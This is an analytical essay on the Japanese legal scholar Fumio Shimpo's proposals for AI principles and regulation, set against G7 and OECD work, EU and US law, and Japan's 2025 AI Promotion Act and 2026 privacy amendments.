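In the 2020 article on AI principles, Shimpo claims that the work of the Conference as a whole was ahead of other countries'. He writes that it had influence through the 2016 meeting of G7 information ministers and then through the OECD's AI recommendation of May 2019.

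The first half is mostly right, but the credit belongs to the earlier study group, because the ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, about six months before the Conference existed. Sanae Takaichi, then the communications minister, handed out the group's eight principles and proposed that the G7 take the lead in international discussions. According to ministry slides in the Cabinet Office's papers, the other countries agreed. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, gives a similar account of the proposal in English, but she also worked for the ministry. These sources are reliable enough on what Takaichi proposed but less so on how much the other governments cared, because agreeing to keep talking commits a minister to very little.

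The government followed up at home in May 2016, when the cabinet revised its IT strategy to include work on AI development principles that other countries could refer to. The timetable for this work ran to the 2021 financial year.

The claim about the OECD is harder to establish. Shimpo does not say which parts of the recommendation came from Japan. In January 2017 the Cabinet Office secretariat told its advisory board that the OECD was starting work on AI in cooperation with the communications ministry. This puts Japan in the discussion more than two years before the recommendation, but the statement again comes from the Japanese government. I know of no independent source that traces any of the OECD's wording to the Japanese draft.

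Comparing the texts does not settle the question either. In Shimpo's summary, the OECD's five principles include transparency, accountability and a combined principle of robustness, security and safety, all of which are in the Japanese draft. The OECD's human-centred values are close to the draft's ethics principle. But only the OECD has a principle on inclusive growth and sustainable development, and only the draft has one on user assistance. There were also many other models by then, since Shimpo had counted 97 sets of principles and guidelines in Japan and abroad by the time of a 2019 talk.

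Shimpo's OECD post could have given him his own way to influence the AI recommendation, but nothing in the record shows that he used it for that.

Japan has limited influence in the OECD and the G7. At the June 2023 meeting, Toshiya Jitsuzumi, an economist on the Conference, complained that Japan has only one vote at the OECD, while in the G7 France, Germany and Italy act together, with the EU as a fourth. He wanted officials to start persuading other countries' experts before the text was settled. By then the two bodies were also influencing Japan's own guidelines. Takamura told the meeting that the G7 would agree on the ideas, the OECD would revise its principles, and Japan would then write its guidelines to put both into practice.

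## Comparing Japan, the EU and the US: from voluntary principles to law

Shimpo had argued for years that AI and robots needed principles, but by the end of 2019 he worried that there would soon be too many of them and that they would mean too little. He set out this concern in a talk to a communications ministry study group on 19 December 2019 and in the 2020 article "Do AI principles work?". Both compare Japan with the US and the EU and propose that Japan write AI principles into law.

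### Ninety-seven documents

For the talk, Shimpo listed 97 sets of principles, guidelines and related reports from Japan and abroad, and sorted them by who issued them.

| Issued by | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies, on AI or robots in general | 24 | RoboLaw, the Japanese ministry's AI guidelines |
| Public bodies, on one field | 8 | Germany on automated driving, Britain on health data |
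| Private bodies | 41 | Partnership on AI, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence |
| Companies | 24 | Sony, SAP, Google |

The sorting is rough, with Italy's digital agency listed among the companies and Australia's industry department among the private bodies. Some items, such as an American research strategy, are not principles. The AI Now Institute's annual reports account for three entries.

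Shimpo concluded from the survey that the EU had started first, followed by the US and Japan, and that companies began publishing principles in 2019. The list supports the claim about companies only for Japan. Without the misfiled entries, seven company documents date from 2018, five date from 2019, and seven are undated. Four of the five Japanese company documents are from 2019. Shimpo also estimated that about ten Japanese companies had published principles by then, so the list probably missed about half of them.

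A list like this is good evidence of who was publishing and roughly when, but not of whether anybody changed a product because of a principle. Shimpo expected academics to produce many tables showing which documents mention which principles, and thought such work necessary at an early stage. But he thought competing lists of principles weakened one another, and wanted a single agreed set.

Nearly half the slides are about autonomous weapons, which Shimpo used as a hard test of whether principles work. Governments had been discussing ten draft principles under a UN weapons convention, including one that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use a weapon. Shimpo thought campaigns and talks could influence governments but not terrorists, who can already arm a cheap drone. This shows that principles can do little about people who never accepted them, though Shimpo did not think it made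 the talks pointless.

### The trouble with copied promises

Shimpo forecast a boom in AI principles in 2020. The companies that had already published principles had mostly thought them through for themselves. He expected later companies to act out of fear of missing out, and some to copy existing principles. He gave no examples of copied AI principles, and drew his evidence from privacy policies instead.

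The APPI required companies to publish certain facts about the personal data they held, but it did not require a privacy policy. A 2004 cabinet policy encouraged companies to write one, and many copied theirs from another company. Some early copies still contained the other company's name. By 2011 a government consumer panel was reporting that privacy policies had become largely a formality.

Shimpo blamed the incentives. A company broke no law by having no policy, and ignoring its own policy did not break the APPI as long as it had published the facts the law required. The reform under discussion in 2019 would have required companies to publish more facts without changing this.

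In the United States, by contrast, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company fails to protect customers' data as its privacy policy promises, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, can treat the policy as deceptive. The FTC can hold a hearing and order the company to stop, or ask a court for an injunction. A company that disobeys the order faces a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Shimpo gave the maximum penalty as $10,000, which was already out of date. The FTC adjusts the maximum for inflation and set it at $53,088 in January 2025.

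So the fine is usually for defying the regulator rather than for the original broken promise. Section 5 also doesn't cover some industries, including banks and airlines, which have their own regulators.

A larger difficulty with using it as a model for AI is that a law against false statements rewards companies for promising very little. An investigator can check a promise such as "We delete recordings after 30 days", but "We respect human dignity", which is much more like a typical AI principle, is almost impossible to prove false.

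### How the EU got from principles to regulation

After RoboLaw, an EU ethics group proposed basic principles for AI and robots in March 2018. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines. Under these guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements, including human oversight and transparency.

Shimpo was most interested in the list of questions that the expert group had written to accompany its principles. Developers could use the list to assess a system, and organisations tried it out until the end of 2019. In his view, the group had recognised that principles are not much use until somebody works out how to apply them.

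The next step was a white paper on regulation. Shimpo had to rely on a leaked version, and warned readers that it was unofficial. The leaked version identified gaps in existing law. For example, EU product liability rules covered products but not services, so they might not apply to an AI system used in health care or finance. The options ranged from voluntary measures to binding rules for high-risk uses.

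Shimpo saw AI regulation following the same pattern as data protection. The EU passed a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and other countries had to respond each time. Japan had set out AI principles early, and he did not want it to lose that lead when discussion turned to legislation.

### Is privacy a good precedent?

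Shimpo was optimistic that AI principles could become law around the world, mainly because the OECD's voluntary privacy principles had. When the OECD published them in 1980, many member countries had no privacy law. By 2020 every member had one, and many other countries had built the same eight principles into their laws.

The precedent is real but weaker than it looks, partly because the two OECD documents asked governments for different things. According to Shimpo, the 1980 guidelines asked governments to take the principles into account in their national law. In his summary, the 2019 recommendation on AI asks them to invest in research, build digital infrastructure, create a helpful policy environment, train workers and cooperate internationally, but not to legislate the principles.

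The EU's influence also makes it hard to tell how much the OECD principles achieved by themselves. A country that wanted to exchange data with Europe had a commercial reason to pass a privacy law, whatever it thought of the OECD.

Shimpo also saw the OECD's 2013 revision of its privacy guidelines, which left the eight principles unchanged, as confirmation that they were universal. Yet in his slides he attributes their survival to disagreement among members. The EU wanted to treat privacy as a fundamental right, while others stressed new services such as cloud computing and social networks. The principles may therefore have lasted because members could not agree on a replacement, which would not show that they were universal.

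Finally, privacy principles all cover one kind of activity, handling personal data, while AI principles have to cover a hiring program, a chatbot and a delivery robot, and "safety" means something different for each.

The slides add Shimpo's own account of his work at the OECD to the official Japanese records. He says he told colleagues on its privacy and security working party in September 2016 that AI and robots needed basic principles, and he presents this as the starting point for the OECD's AI recommendation. The only change he documents is a phrase added to the working party's terms of reference, about "paying due attention to emergence of new technologies". That phrase falls far short of a set of AI principles, and he stepped down as vice-chair two months later. He may well have been among the first to raise the idea there, but there is little evidence of a larger role.

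### Two remedies

Shimpo proposed requiring organisations by law to publish their AI principles. The law could then treat a gap between an organisation's principles and its conduct as a violation. He had proposed the same idea for privacy policies to Japan's data protection regulator in May 2019. Japanese law already imposes a similar duty on financial firms, which must publish their policies on approaching customers and on conflicts of interest.

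Foreign readers could easily miss this proposal because the article's English abstract, *Have Our General AI Principles Worked?* (2020), describes it as rules "following a decision announcement by the Government", which sounds like a ministry announcement.

He also proposed a basic act, a statute that sets the aims and principles of a policy field and leaves detailed duties to other laws. He called it the Basic Act on Promoting the Use of Emerging Technology, or "Ematech", and hoped that a law to promote technology would avoid the objections industry had raised to his principles in 2015.

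The 2019 slides contain a one-page sketch of the act, covering competitiveness, research, education, regional economies, equal access and the safety of new technology. Shimpo adapted it from Japan's basic act on the internet and telecommunications, and wrote "copy" on the slide. Its headings do not include transparency, accountability or privacy, so it omits most of what AI principles normally cover.

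Neither remedy would be enough alone, because a basic act would impose no penalties and a legal duty to publish principles would still allow every company to publish the same vague ones. Parliament could instead put the common principles in the basic act and require each company to disclose how it applies them, which would at least make copying harder. Shimpo did not go into this much detail, and he did not say which companies would have to publish, who would check or what the penalty would be.

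### Data protection when nobody notices the collection

Shimpo wrote about privacy in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, also in 2020. According to *Are AI and data technology outpacing the law?*, Keio University's summary of the article, he was concerned that AI works inside everyday devices "without us even being aware of the fact". People who do not know that a device is learning about their lives cannot object to it.

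He thought the APPI was not equipped for this. Even after its 2015 revision, it did not settle whether large technology companies were lawfully using the vast amounts of information people generate on their phones. He also warned that an AI system might make discriminatory decisions, and that a chatbot's suggestions might narrow a customer's choices. Traditional robot safety standards would not help much with a drone that flies well but films people through their windows.

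National law could not solve all of this because the data cross borders, so Shimpo wanted an international framework. He cited two early steps towards one. The first was the January 2019 arrangement for data transfers between Japan and the EU. The second was "Data Free Flow with Trust", the Japanese government's proposal at that year's G20 summit for moving data freely while protecting them. However, free movement and protection can conflict, and the slogan does not establish which takes priority.

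Shimpo's later work addressed notice more directly. Keio University lists a 2023 conference paper he wrote with Hiroshi Ishiguro and others on how a notification from a robot affects whether people let it use their personal information. In January 2025 he published an article on what the 2020 and 2021 revisions of the APPI mean for libraries.

### The APPI in 2026

Japan's parliament amended the APPI again on 10 July 2026, loosening consent rules that affect AI development. Until now a company has generally needed consent to collect sensitive information, such as medical history or criminal records, or to pass personal data to another company. The amendment removes the need for consent when companies share data, or collect sensitive information that is already public, solely to produce statistics. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator, counts some AI development as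 producing statistics, provided the finished model no longer corresponds to particular individuals.

In return, companies must publish their names and what they are developing. A company that shares data must also have a written agreement with the recipient, who may not use the data for anything else. A company that collects sensitive information under the exception may not use that information for anything else either. The regulator was still working on the detailed rules in October 2026.

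This is the closest Japan has come to Shimpo's disclosure remedy, although nothing suggests that he inspired it. It improves on his remedy in one respect, because companies have to disclose facts instead of principles, so a regulator can check whether a company is training the model it described.

The bill is less reassuring about data collection that people don't notice. A notice on a website helps only those who look for it, and people can no longer rely on being asked first. Harumichi Yuasa, writing in the business magazine *Toyo Keizai* in September 2026, warned that the change raises the risk of privacy violations and crime. The Communists, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito were among the parties that voted against the bill in committee, according to the Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*.

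The amendment should make enforcement somewhat easier. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), law professor Katsuya Uga explains that the regulator could previously order a company to act only if the company had ignored a recommendation and serious harm was imminent. An emergency procedure allowed orders without a recommendation, but the regulator had used it once in 20 years. The amendment lowers both thresholds and introduces financial surcharges. Uga welcomes this as a first step, but regrets that the surcharges are limited and that the bill does not let consumer groups sue.

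### Shimpo's turn to product safety

By 2023 Shimpo had moved beyond his two remedies. In *ＡＩ規正論*, an article on regulating AI, he admits that he had doubted whether voluntary principles worked but had not been able to say what regulation should look like. He criticises Japan for losing momentum after the OECD adopted its AI principles, and Japanese commentators for treating "regulation" as if it meant "prohibition".

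His new model was the EU's AI bill, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allows high-risk ones, such as software for choosing job applicants, under strict conditions. Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier has to show that it meets the requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

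Shimpo proposed a Japanese version, in which technical standards would define what a safe AI system has to do, suppliers would prove that their systems complied, and a mark like the one on Japanese electrical appliances would show buyers that they did. A new AI commission would oversee the scheme. He hoped that Japan could set standards for others to follow, but conceded that the EU was well ahead.

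Required testing answers the objection to vague principles much better than compulsory disclosure does, because a supplier can fail a test, but somebody has to write the tests. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026. In November 2025, with the technical standards running late, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

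### Japan's basic act without duties

Japan passed its own AI law on 28 May 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as an "innovation-first" approach, and the government's reasons for the bill support that description. The Cabinet Office complained that Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023 and that only 9% of its people used generative AI. But it also cited a survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use.

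The act's form is close to what Shimpo had proposed. According to the government's one-page summary, it sets out basic ideas, including competitiveness and transparency, and creates a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister. The government must draw up a basic plan and guidelines, and it can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights. The resemblance is weak evidence that Shimpo influenced the act, since Japanese basic acts tend to follow the same pattern, as his own borrowing from them shows.

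The act does very little of what Shimpo wanted statutory disclosure to do. One Asia Lawyers Group, a network of law firms, points out that the act contains no penalties and that only one of its 28 articles really addresses companies. That article tells them to cooperate with government policy. The details are in a December 2025 guideline and in the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026.

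Shimpo is not known to have published any comment on the act. No title on Keio's list of his papers mentions it, but the list ends in June 2025, when most of the act took effect, so the list is weak evidence of his opinion.

The government may go further, as it promised to keep actively reviewing the AI law in its second basic plan, which the cabinet approved in July 2026. In response to the draft plan, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, had asked for self-regulation based on guidelines. It also wanted companies that follow the guidelines to face less liability when something goes wrong, arguing that they would otherwise have no incentive to comply. Shimpo made a very similar complaint about voluntary principles, but he wanted to penalise companies that broke their promises rather than reward those that kept them.
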